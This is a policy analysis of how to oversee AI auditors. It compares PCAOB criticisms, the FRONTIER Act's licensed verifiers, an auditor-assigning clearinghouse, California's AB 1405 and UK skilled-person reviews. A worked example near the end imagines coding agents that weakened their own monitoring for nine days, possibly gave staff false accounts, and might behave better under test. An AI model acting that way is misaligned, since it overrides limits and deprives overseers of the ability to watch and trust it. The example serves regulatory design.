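Christina Ho, who served on the board for more than four years, sets out the critics' case in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, starting with the board's cost. Its budget grew by 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, and in 2025 it was larger than that of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees a derivatives market worth trillions of dollars. In her view, a body that can tax thousands of companies has no natural reason to economise, and the SEC approved each increase. The board has since cut its 2026 budget by 9 percent.

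Erica Williams, then the board's chair, defended its size by arguing that the inspections required by law need at least 480 experienced staff (speech excerpted in Bramwell (2025), *PCAOB Chair 'Deeply Troubled' By GOP's Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*). The inspectors average 22 years of experience, speak 33 languages between them and work in more than 50 jurisdictions. That makes the programme expensive, but it doesn't explain why the programme needed 40 percent more money in three years.

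Some of the cost also falls on organisations that the board doesn't oversee. Research described by MIT Sloan found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act shrank the pool of auditors available to everyone. Annual increases in nonprofits' audit fees more than doubled, and a nonprofit's chance of losing its auditor doubled.

Christina Ho also thinks the board duplicates the SEC, which can discipline auditors itself. She would merge the board into the SEC within three years, or at least move its enforcement there. Williams replied that a merger could disrupt inspections for years. Many foreign governments admit PCAOB inspectors only under negotiated agreements, and none of these agreements allows the SEC to take over. This is a strong argument for keeping the existing board, but it has little bearing on whether a legislature should create a separate board for AI or give the job to an existing regulator.

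The complaint about rule-bound audits concerns the quality of the inspections. According to Christina Ho, inspectors fault auditors who reached the right conclusion but can't show that they followed each prescribed step. She points out that reported deficiencies rose while fewer companies had to correct their published accounts. About 27 percent of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 were for minor infractions, such as forms filed a few days late.

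The corrections are weaker evidence than they look because they include only the errors that somebody found, and inspections may be one reason there are fewer of them. An undocumented audit may also have reached the right result by luck, and an inspector who has only the working papers can't tell luck from skill. Spending enforcement time on late forms is harder to defend.

The board now plans to reorganise its routine inspections around firms' quality-control systems, a change many firms support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). This may well reduce box-ticking. But criticisms of quality control are the ones the Act keeps secret if the firm fixes them in time, so the public could learn less about auditors. In 2019 a report from the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had already called the board "toothless",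 according to Baylor Business Review's *On Closer Inspection*.

Market concentration limits how tough the board can be. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, and more than 600 small auditors left the market. The board's defenders can answer that the weaker ones left, and Liu and Matsuno cite research showing little effect on the remaining firms' market shares. Consolidation also has other causes. George Botic, then the acting chair, warned in December 2025 that private equity's purchases of accounting firms could concentrate the market further, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*. But four firms audit most of the market by value, so revoking one's registration would send a large part of corporate America to the other three. That makes the board's heaviest penalty least credible against the largest firms.

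### What AI auditing doesn't have

When the PCAOB was created, companies already followed detailed accounting rules and the profession had its own auditing standards. The Act required the board to adopt professional standards as a starting point and gave it 270 days to show that it was ready to work. An AI board would first have to help decide what counts as a sufficient test for bioweapons knowledge or a safe enough result. Until then, a finding that an auditor had "not enough evidence" would mean little more than that the inspector would have done the work differently.

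The board could also hire from a mature profession. Its inspectors had typically spent a decade in public accounting before joining, whereas nobody has audited frontier models for that long. If there are only a few competent AI auditors, a purge like the one after 2002 might leave developers without an auditor.

Accounting can also tolerate slow oversight. In August 2026, the board published the results of its 2025 inspections, which covered audits that were already finished. If an AI board took that long to report on an audit, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

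Because there are so few AI developers, a board could inspect every audit, whereas the PCAOB has to sample from thousands. That would strengthen deterrence, but each client would also be worth far more to its auditor, which would weaken it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI auditor has three clients worth $10 million each, and that the board inspects every audit and catches half of the bad ones. To deter a bad audit, the penalty must exceed $20 million, which could bankrupt a firm of that size. Raising the fine beyond what the firm can pay adds no deterrence. It may be more effective to reduce what the auditor gains by pleasing the client, for instance by having a public body assign auditors to developers.

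## Proposals for a public body that licenses and disciplines AI auditors

Researchers proposed oversight boards for AI auditors before any legislature took up the idea. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues studied how finance, environmental protection and health care organise outside audits. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account, because their effect depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens after a bad report. They recommended a board to accredit and oversee auditors and a national system for reporting incidents.

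In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues focus more on what auditors should check. They argue that publishing fixed standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards accumulate, companies ignore them and the technology changes. They prefer a permanent board that keeps revising its methods, as comparable bodies do in aviation and accounting.

Hacking tests show why they might be right. A standard written in early 2025 could have used expert-level hacking challenges as its warning threshold. About a year later, Claude Mythos Preview was passing most of them, and it was more useful to test whether it could take over a whole network.

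Without a board of some kind, developers can call almost any auditor "independent". In a White House accord released on 29 September 2026, AI companies committed to using outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or how they should handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. Her firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

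### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of auditor

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are private bodies that judge whether a developer's risk controls are good enough.

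The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it, and the monetary thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | None required, but must disclose how far third parties helped assess each new model |
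| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly compliance audit by a third party, who needs no licence |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model for $500 million, Congress would have to amend the law to require that company to have an auditor.

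The yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois law, including its rules on note-taking. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The bill improves on the Illinois law in one respect, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer couldn't pass simply by promising very little. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer. But the bill gives nobody the power to bar an auditor who does the job badly, so the auditors of middle-tier developers would have no overseer.

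An IVO has a harder job than the compliance auditor. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, the auditor certifies only that a developer follows its framework, whereas the IVO judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate. The bill defines "adequate" by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

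This is difficult because no existing test can reliably distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 100 chance, and that difference can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion at the lower chance, so the model passes, but $100 billion at the higher chance, so it fails.

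### How an IVO would get its licence and do its work

An applicant for a licence would send the Under Secretary a plan describing the tests and measures the applicant wants to use, how the applicant will keep them up to date and follow up on problems, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary could approve the plan only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts could advise on particular risks.

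The government would therefore set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each IVO's methods, but the IVOs would develop most of the methods themselves. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. It expects competing verifiers to improve their methods.

Once hired, the IVO gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer can impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO has to report any material limit on what it saw. Its assessment covers models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases.

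The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This removes an opportunity for pressure that exists in PCAOB inspections, where an accounting firm can contest a draft of its report in private. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

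The bill also sets deadlines for acting on problems an IVO finds between reports. If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplement. If it finds that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

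A bad report wouldn't otherwise stop a release. Developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but the bill itself doesn't require them to follow the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules might, however, specify when developers must take corrective action.

### Who chooses the IVO, and who inspects it?

The developer would choose its own licensed IVO. The bill leaves most of the protection against conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, whose rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding and show "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". That's an awkward requirement for a firm that may earn most of its income from three or four AI companies. The developer can't make payment for the yearly compliance audit depend on the result. The provisions on IVOs contain no such ban, although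 the rules could add one.

The effect of competition also depends on how developers choose an independent verification organization (IVO). A developer that wants to find real dangers will hire the IVO with the best tests, as Fathom hopes, but one in a hurry may prefer the IVO whose approved plan is easiest to satisfy. If several developers do the same, the stricter IVOs will lose business.

Regular inspection could offset some of this pressure, but the bill doesn't require it. The PCAOB inspects the files of the largest accounting firms every year. The Under Secretary could do something similar, because IVOs would have to keep their supporting material for at least five years and hand it over on request. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. That would be better than a PCAOB inspection in one way, because the second examiner would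 look at the developer and its models as well as the first examiner's papers. The Under Secretary would not have to use either power, but could add inspections through the licensing rules, which have to cover oversight as well as entry.

The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress once a year on how many independent verification organizations (IVOs) exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are from the industry. These reports could show whether two firms had taken over the market, but they wouldn't detect an individual IVO skipping a test.

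### What an IVO stands to lose

The main penalty for an IVO is losing its licence. The Under Secretary's rules would have to require this in six situations:

- The IVO's plan turns out to be materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan badly enough to impair its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified fail to reach acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.
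- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other obligations under the Act.

The bill's fines apply to developers, so an IVO that knowingly misrepresented its findings could lose its licence but would face no fine under the Act.

A licensed IVO would also be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Even then, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence. The threat of lawsuits helps deter misconduct by accounting firms, so losing it here would be significant. But the bill defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes at least a billion dollars of damage. Few small organisations could insure themselves against that, and without immunity there might be no applicants for a licence.

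The threat of revocation deters leniency only if the chance of being caught is high enough. Suppose an IVO has three equally valuable clients and will lose one unless it is lenient. If it is lenient and gets caught, it loses all three. Leniency is then profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below one in three. There are no regular inspections and catastrophes are rare, so the chance could easily be lower than that.

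The licensing office could also find it hard to revoke a licence. If there were only two or three IVOs, revoking one licence might leave a developer with nobody to assess it, which is the problem the PCAOB has with the Big Four. The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for clients, so it would never begin if nobody qualified or the Under Secretary approved nobody.

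The Under Secretary would have much less independence than the PCAOB's five members, who serve fixed terms and collect a levy. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no term of office. Developers would pay fees to cover the cost of their registration, but the bill provides no fee income for licensing and supervising IVOs, so Congress would have to fund that work.

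### Supporters, critics and prospects

The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed one, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The later bill reserves IVOs for much larger companies and takes licensing away from CAISI, which has to act as industry's main contact in government.

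Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

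The bill's supporters include OpenAI and Fathom, and *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes them as a broad coalition. Anthropic's framework, published soon after the June draft, goes further than the bill. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators.

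Much of the criticism is that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the kind of statute this clause targets, so the country's first compulsory audit of frontier developers would be blocked before it began. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. An online essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, adds that nothing ties the ban on state laws to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the ban could survive and leave developers with neither federal nor state duties in these areas.

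In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but draws on accounting to argue that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. For example, an IVO that wants to know why a company released a model in March needs to see what its managers wrote in March. The bill requires developers to keep the material behind each assessment, but this doesn't help if nobody recorded the reasons for a decision when it was made.

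### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose who examines it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes removing that choice. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits private auditors against minimum standards, oversees them, pools industry fees to pay for audits, and assigns auditors to developers.

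Under the clearinghouse, a developer couldn't dismiss an auditor that embarrassed it, and the same public body would assign the auditor's next job regardless of what the developer thought. Researchers have tested a version of this arrangement, with random assignment, in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Pooled fees could also help new auditors get started. A small research group with a good test for bioweapons knowledge might lack the contacts to win work from Google, but the clearinghouse could accredit the group and assign it to Google.

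The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. This is one reason it prefers private auditors under public oversight to direct public audit. Private auditors would put some distance between the president and the tests. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and whoever controlled it could send a friendly auditor to a favoured company and a hostile one to a rival. A fixed rotation or a lottery among qualified auditors would make that much harder.

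The fee is also voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline to join, as Anthropic declined to give UK AISI a model in September. The clearinghouse would need either a law requiring participation or customers who refuse to buy from companies that stay out.

### What California has enacted

California's law on registering AI auditors, AB 1405, passed its last formal step on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, when the ban on unregistered auditors starts.

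The scheme resembles a register of tradespeople more than an IVO licence. Auditors give the agency specified information, pay an annual fee and display their registration number in advertisements. They must sign a statement that each audit followed the law, and they can't take on a client if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate alleged violations, strike an auditor off the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants get partial exemptions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

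The law's revolving-door rules became weaker as it went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore give a developer a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The start date also moved from 2027 to 2029.

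Governor Newsom signed a second bill, SB 813, at the same time, CIO Dive reported. It sets up IVOs under a voluntary framework run by the same agency and takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The California State Assembly's analysis describes the IVOs as "super-auditors" who can judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. Fathom sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it. Singapore has also chosen a voluntary approach, in which accredited testing firms gain recognition and introductions to customers, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*.

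The federal bill might leave much of California's scheme in place, because it would block state laws that impose duties on developers, while AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors.

### The three designs side by side

The table compares the FRONTIER Act's treatment of IVOs with the clearinghouse and AB 1405.

| Function | FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | Clearinghouse | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Licence, after approval of the IVO's plan and independence | Accreditation against minimum standards | Registration, with information and a fee |
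| Standards | Minimum rules from the Under Secretary, plus each IVO's approved methods | Set through accreditation | Rules on conduct, independence and reporting |
| Assignment | The developer chooses | The clearinghouse assigns | The client chooses |
| Inspection | Possible on request, not regular | Direct government oversight of auditing firms | Investigation of alleged violations |
| Sanctions | Loss of licence | Presumably loss of accreditation and of further work | Removal from the register, referral for enforcement |
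| Funding of audits | The developer | Pooled, opt-in industry fees | The client |
| Overseer | An Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | A new federal clearinghouse | A state agency under the governor |

AB 1405 is the only one of these designs that a legislature has enacted, though its register and its ban on unregistered auditors are not yet in place. It also does the least to check whether an auditor can do the work. The FRONTIER Act has the strictest entry test and the most detailed duties, but it lets developers choose their auditors. The clearinghouse removes that choice but would be voluntary for developers. A legislature could combine the FRONTIER Act and the clearinghouse by having the Under Secretary assign licensed IVOs to very large developers, who would pay into a common fund.

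### When an approved model does serious harm

Suppose an IVO reports in March that a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. In June, someone uses the developer's model to make a toxin, with help that no public source provides, and 60 people are seriously hurt.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The IVO has seven days to withdraw its March finding once it decides the finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can order another licensed IVO to repeat the assessment.

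The IVO's licence is then in serious danger, because the IVO must lose it if the Under Secretary finds that the model failed to reach acceptable risk mitigation. The bill makes no exception for an IVO that was careful, or even one that followed its approved plan exactly. The IVO's best defence would be that it had warned of the problem and recommended a fix that would have worked, but it gave no such warning.

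But the harm alone doesn't prove that. The legal test is whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its risks, and a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster will occasionally cause one. The IVO would argue that its assessment was sound and the harm was bad luck. The Under Secretary would have a reason to agree, because revocation would also mean admitting that the government had approved a plan that didn't work.

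Because past warnings can save an IVO's licence under a rule like this, IVOs would have an incentive to recommend more fixes than they think necessary. Some of the extra fixes would make models safer, but a long list of minor recommendations would also make an important warning easier to miss.

Under AB 1405, once the register opens, an auditor that causes harm through an honest mistake would probably keep its registration, because the grounds for removal are violations of the law, such as hiding a financial tie to the developer. The PCAOB likewise can't revoke a firm's registration over a single honest mistake.

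As a gentler option, the clearinghouse could stop assigning new audits to the firm during an investigation, without first deciding who was to blame. Developers could not hire the firm on the clearinghouse's behalf in the meantime, and other accredited auditors could take over its work. If the investigation found the firm at fault, the clearinghouse could withdraw its accreditation.

If a developer in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier caused the harm, its compliance auditor would have no licence to lose and could immediately take on another client.

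A fairer rule might immediately pause the auditor's new work and have a second team review the audit. That team would use only the information available in March to judge whether a competent examiner would have found the problem. This would protect an auditor who was merely unlucky, but it requires some agreement about what a competent examiner does.

### Can a board judge auditors before reliable tests exist?

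That agreement doesn't exist yet, which is the most serious objection to all these proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose most important obligations, including third-party audits, rely on methods that nobody has developed. The Center for Democracy and Technology likewise finds little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise.

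The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs. The PCAOB had longer to prepare, and its profession already had standards. In so little time, the Under Secretary might approve whatever methods the first applicants used. Licensing could then make things worse, because the public would trust a government-approved report more than the tests behind it justified. Later applicants with better methods might also have to justify departing from the approved ones.

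The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government should license private verifiers precisely because the tests don't exist. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A law that gave such groups guaranteed access and paying clients would attract money and talent to the science of measurement. Manheim and colleagues' case for boards supports the same conclusion, since a board is most useful while standards are still changing.

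This is a good argument for creating more examiners, but a weaker one for punishing them. Guaranteed access and steady income could produce better tests, and in the meantime an IVO would see far more than the public does. But the bill also requires an official to certify that a plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk, and to revoke the licence later if it wasn't. Nobody could honestly certify that today for a risk like engineered pandemics.

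An overseer could already judge many other things. It could check whether an auditor had money at stake in the developer, ran the tests it had promised, kept the records, disclosed what it hadn't been allowed to see and reported the results accurately. It could also have a second team repeat part of the work and compare the findings. Congress could base the first licences on these checks and require only that an IVO use methods as good as any available and state their limits. The Under Secretary could then tighten the requirements one risk at a time, perhaps starting with hacking, where examiners can already watch a model attack a simulated network and measure how far it gets.

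## The case for reviews commissioned by a regulator

British financial regulators can order a skilled person review, in which an outside expert answers their question at the firm's expense. Because the regulator wants one answer about one company, the review doesn't require a licensed profession or an agreed test for every danger. An AI regulator with the same power could control the question without employing every kind of specialist. It might need an expert in reading AI agents' logs one month and a virologist the next, and few agencies could keep both on staff.

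### Section 166, step by step

The power comes from section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, and two regulators use it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms behave towards customers and markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound.

A regulator can order a review of any matter on which it could already demand information or documents, even if it doesn't suspect the firm of breaking a rule. The PRA uses reviews to find and measure risks, monitor known risks, stop risks from growing, or deal with damage already done. Before ordering a review, it considers how cooperative the firm has been, whether it trusts the firm to report on itself objectively, and whether its own staff have the expertise and time to do the work themselves.

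The PRA normally discusses its requirements with the firm, then sends a written notice setting out the report's purpose, scope and timetable. The firm can comment on the scope but doesn't decide it.

The firm usually proposes an expert, the regulator approves the choice, and the firm signs the contract. The regulator can also name the expert the firm must hire, or hire the expert itself. Under the original wording of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the firm had to supply the report. Parliament gave the regulator the power to hire the expert itself in 2012.

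The regulators keep a panel of approved firms, sorted by subject. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, the FCA hires from this panel when it contracts with an expert directly, but a firm that does the contracting itself may propose someone outside the panel. The PRA checks for conflicts of interest before it approves an expert. For example, someone who helped build a bank's computer system may be the wrong person to judge whether it works.

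The firm must give the expert whatever help the expert reasonably requires, and so must anyone who supplies, or has supplied, services to the firm in connection with the matter. A court can enforce this duty with an injunction.

An expert hired by the PRA reports to it directly. If the firm hires the expert, the report normally reaches the PRA through the firm, which could give the firm a chance to tone it down. The PRA therefore expects to receive every draft at the same time as the firm, so it can see what changed after the firm commented. It can also meet the expert without the firm, and the expert can sometimes raise a serious matter with the PRA before telling the firm.

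The report isn't binding. The regulator decides how to respond and has to use its other powers to order changes or impose a fine. The PRA rarely commissions a review to support enforcement. When it does, it normally warns the expert before the work starts, because the findings will need a different kind of evidence. But it may also use a report commissioned for another purpose in a later enforcement case.

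### Thirty-one reviews in a year

The FCA commissioned 31 reviews in 2025/26, and 11 expert firms did them. The FCA appointed the expert in 5 cases, and the regulated firm did so in the other 26.

| Subject | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Financial crime | 12 |
| Controls and risk management | 8 |
| Governance, accountability, strategy and culture | 4 |
| Conduct of business | 3 |
| Adequate financial resources | 2 |
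| Client assets | 1 |
| Technology and information management | 1 |

Only one of the year's reviews was mainly about technology, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the method would handle a difficult question about an AI model.

Only three of the 31 reviews concerned firms with a dedicated FCA supervision team. There are far fewer such firms, which may explain the low number, but it also fits the idea that a review is most useful when nobody at the regulator already knows the company well.

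The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Three of them, all in insurance, cost about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million.

### From banks to online platforms and personal data

Parliament has since given similar powers to two regulators that deal with technology companies. One is Ofcom, the communications regulator, which oversees social media, search engines and other online services. Its power comes from section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 10 January 2024. Ofcom faces a stricter test than a financial regulator does, because it can require a report only if it considers one necessary to assess a failure or possible failure to comply, or to understand the level of risk at a company that may fail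 to comply.

The duty to help the expert is wider than in finance, because it covers the company's current and former workers and other providers of internet services. That could be valuable in AI, where the engineer who designed a safeguard may have left for a rival. Ofcom expects to reserve these reports for more serious or complex cases, and lists a lack of in-house skills as a reason to order one.

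Section 122 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to appoint an expert and obtain a report in one situation, before it orders a company to use technology against terrorist or child abuse content. But Ofcom (2026) told Parliament in February that this part of the regime was not yet active. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), published in August, lists the expert report among the regulator's tools, but its examples are of warnings, negotiated commitments and formal investigations.

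The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gained its version more recently. Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets it make an organisation commission a report from an "approved person", whom the organisation nominates. If the ICO finds the nominee unsuitable, it must give reasons and approve someone else. If the organisation doesn't nominate anyone in time, the ICO chooses. The organisation always arranges and pays for the report, so the ICO can't hire the expert itself, as the FCA can. The law firm Kingsley Napley likens the power to the FCA's reviews.

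The ICO's power took effect on 5 February 2026, according to another law firm, Magrath. In a June update to *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), the ICO said it aimed to publish final guidance before using its new powers, but would act sooner in the most serious cases. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

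It may be hard to tell when the first report happens, because the regulator would order it through an assessment notice. The ICO doesn't typically announce these notices, according to the draft of its *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025). An organisation can appeal to a tribunal and, unless the request is urgent, needn't comply until the appeal ends.

### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

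The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets online platforms choose their own auditors. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

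The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't. The platform must also publish the audit report, with confidential parts removed.

| Power | When it applies | Who appoints the expert | Who sets the question |
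|---|---|---|---|
| Section 166 (finance) | Whenever the regulator could demand information | The firm with approval, or the regulator | The regulator |
| Section 104 (online safety) | A possible failure to comply, or a risk of one | The provider with approval, or Ofcom | Ofcom |
| Approved person report (data protection) | As part of an assessment of compliance | The organisation, with approval | The regulator |
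| Article 37 (large EU platforms) | Every year | The platform | The Digital Services Act |

Audits under Article 37 take place whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, and the public can read the results. But the auditor wants to be hired again next year and has to cover a long list of legal duties, so it may not look very hard at any one of them. A section 166 review examines a single matter in depth, but only after a regulator has thought to ask about it. Outsiders seldom see the report, so they can't easily judge whether the expert did good work.

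A legislature could use both required audits and commissioned reviews for AI. For instance, the auditor that Illinois will require from 2028 might report that a developer had not followed its own safety framework. A regulator could then commission a second expert to find out why.

### A worked example: agents that weaken their own monitoring

Suppose a British AI regulator had a power like section 166. A developer tells the regulator that some coding agents, instructed to cut the cost of an internal computing cluster, changed the settings of the system that monitors them. For nine days, the monitor checked one session in fifty instead of all of them. The developer has restored the settings and believes nothing harmful happened. The regulator can't simply accept this, because the monitor that would have revealed any harm skipped most of the sessions.

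The notice might ask the expert six questions:

1. Which monitoring settings did the agents change, on which systems, and for how long?
2. What instructions and permissions did the agents have, and did any person approve the change?
3. What did the agents do in the sessions that the monitor skipped?
4. Did any agent give staff a false account of what it had done?
5. If the current agents get the same task, how often do they try to weaken the monitor?
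6. When did managers learn of the change, and had anything similar happened before?

The regulator might want answers to the first three questions within two weeks, because the company is still using the agents, and to the rest within eight. It would be sensible not to ask whether the model is safe to release, because that would turn a review of one incident into an open-ended audit.

To answer the third question, the expert needs records that the agents couldn't have altered, such as the cloud provider's own logs. A duty like the one in section 166 would require the cloud provider to help. The expert also needs the agents' written reasoning, the history of changes to the monitoring code, and interviews with the engineers who gave the instructions. For the fifth question, the expert needs the same version of the model and a sealed copy of the cluster, but probably not the weights.

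The fifth answer would be less conclusive than it might look. If the expert repeats the task 300 times and no agent touches the monitor, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a week could then have up to 100 attempts in that time. The agents might also behave better in the test than in normal use because they recognise it as a test.

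An expert without conflicts of interest would be hard to find. One candidate may have tested the same model before release and have an interest in showing that the earlier test missed nothing. Another may sell monitoring software to the developer. A less obvious conflict is that the expert may use the developer's model to read millions of lines of logs, and that model might overlook what a related model did. The regulator could require the expert to use a different company's model and to check a sample of the logs by hand.

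If the agents had permissions that were too broad but the logs show no harm, the regulator could close the case after getting a written commitment to tighten the permissions. If the expert can't reconstruct part of the nine days, the regulator might require a second set of logs that agents can't change, and restrict the agents until the company has installed it. If the expert finds that managers had hidden earlier cases, the regulator should open a formal investigation. The last two responses would require legal powers beyond the review itself.

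### Who pays, and who is independent?

A review can cost a firm millions of pounds even if the firm has done nothing wrong, and section 166 itself contains no right of appeal. Forvis Mazars' *Skilled Persons (s166) Reviews* calls a review potentially "intrusive, stressful and expensive", although the consultancy sells help with the process and so benefits when firms fear it.

Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, wanted firms to stop assuming that a review meant they had done "something bad", according to Barnett Waddingham's *Skilled Persons Reviews*. The PRA also considers whether the firm would benefit from the work or should have done it already. The price isn't a serious problem for the biggest AI developers, since even £2.5 million is less than 1 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin. A small developer could reasonably object to the price,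 but a levy on the whole industry could cover reviews that find no fault.

The experts' independence is a bigger worry. The same few consultancies work for the regulators and for the firms under review. Baringa's *FCA Skilled Person Reviews (s166)* advertises both the consultancy's place on the regulators' panel and its help for firms that have received a notice or fear one. Forvis Mazars likewise offers to act as the expert or to support a firm that another expert is reviewing. A consultancy with a reputation for harsh reports might lose both kinds of work from the industry.

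The regulator can reduce this risk by approving the expert and seeing drafts early, and reduce it further by appointing the expert directly. But the FCA appointed the expert in only about one case in six in 2025/26, and in none of the eight reviews it commissioned between April and June 2026. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than finance has consultants, and most of these evaluators depend on developers for access. An AI regulator would do better to appoint the expert itself by default. A clearinghouse that assigns auditors could supply candidates.

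### Can a regulator contract out its judgment?

*How to survive a section 166 review* (Hamblin, 2016) describes the visit that bank compliance officers dread, in which an inexperienced young regulator realises he lacks the expertise and calls in KPMG. This is a caricature, but both the PRA and Ofcom openly treat a lack of in-house expertise as a reason to bring in an outsider.

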